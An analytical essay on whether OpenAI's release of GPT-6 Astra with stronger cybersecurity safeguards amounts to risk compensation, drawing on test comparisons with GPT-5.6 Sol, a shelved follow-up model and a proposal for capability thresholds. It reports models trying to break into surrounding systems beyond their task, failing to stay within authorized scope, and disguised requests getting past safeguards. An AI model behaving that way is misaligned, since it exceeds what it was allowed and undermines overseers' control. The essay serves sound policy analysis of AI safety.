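The table gives two of OpenAI's comparisons with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

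| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cybersecurity requests disguised to get past safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task | 56% | 0% |

In the first row, Sol failed to refuse 41% of the forbidden requests and Astra 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's rate. If people made the same number of attempts with both models, the total harm would fall unless each success with Astra did about five times as much damage. A model that can attack well-protected systems might well be that much more dangerous. But this rough calculation leaves out OpenAI's separate filters and its restrictions on who can use the most powerful features. The figures also come from OpenAI's own tests, and real attackers may find methods that those tests missed.

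#### Risk compensation or ordinary caution

The release looks like risk compensation because OpenAI used better safeguards to make a more dangerous model acceptable to release. It could instead have added the same safeguards to Sol and not released Astra. The release also looks like ordinary caution, because OpenAI found a danger, delayed the model, reduced the risk, and withheld the most dangerous features at release. Even a developer without rivals might have done the same, since a more capable model is useful to its customers.

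The better description depends on what OpenAI would have done without the new safeguards. In a made-up example, the yearly risk of a serious cyberattack is 2% with only Sol on the market, 10% if Astra joins it with the old safeguards, and 4% if Astra joins it with the new ones. If OpenAI would have released Astra anyway, the new safeguards cut the risk from 10% to 4%, but if it would have held Astra back, they raised the risk from 2% to 4% by leading to the release.

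OpenAI's framework bars it from releasing a Critical model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Someone who trusts OpenAI to keep that rule should conclude that it would not have released Astra without the safeguards, so the release was a case of risk compensation. Oddly, a cynic who thinks competition would have forced OpenAI to release Astra anyway should see the safeguards as a pure gain.

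The same uncertainty applies to the models that companies released in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse.

The limits on Astra's cybersecurity features suggest that OpenAI didn't trade away the whole safety gain at once, but it expected to loosen some of them later. It warned that the safeguards would at first interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, and told Fortune that it would expand access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Loosening the restrictions because new tests showed they were unnecessary would look like caution, whereas competition would be the more likely reason if OpenAI did so soon after a rival released a similar model, without new evidence about safety.

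Better safeguards haven't always led OpenAI to release its next model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, the company said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Only weeks before that report, OpenAI had emphasized that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within scope. Because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, OpenAI probably gave up less by holding back an update than it would have by withholding its main product.

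People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's November 30 proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new threshold.

By design, developers would then use safety insights to build more powerful systems. This need not increase total risk if the thresholds are set correctly, but a threshold that was too lenient would let every developer move into danger at the same time. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits. It wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models, and it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Each new threshold would therefore probably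 require more safety progress than the one before.
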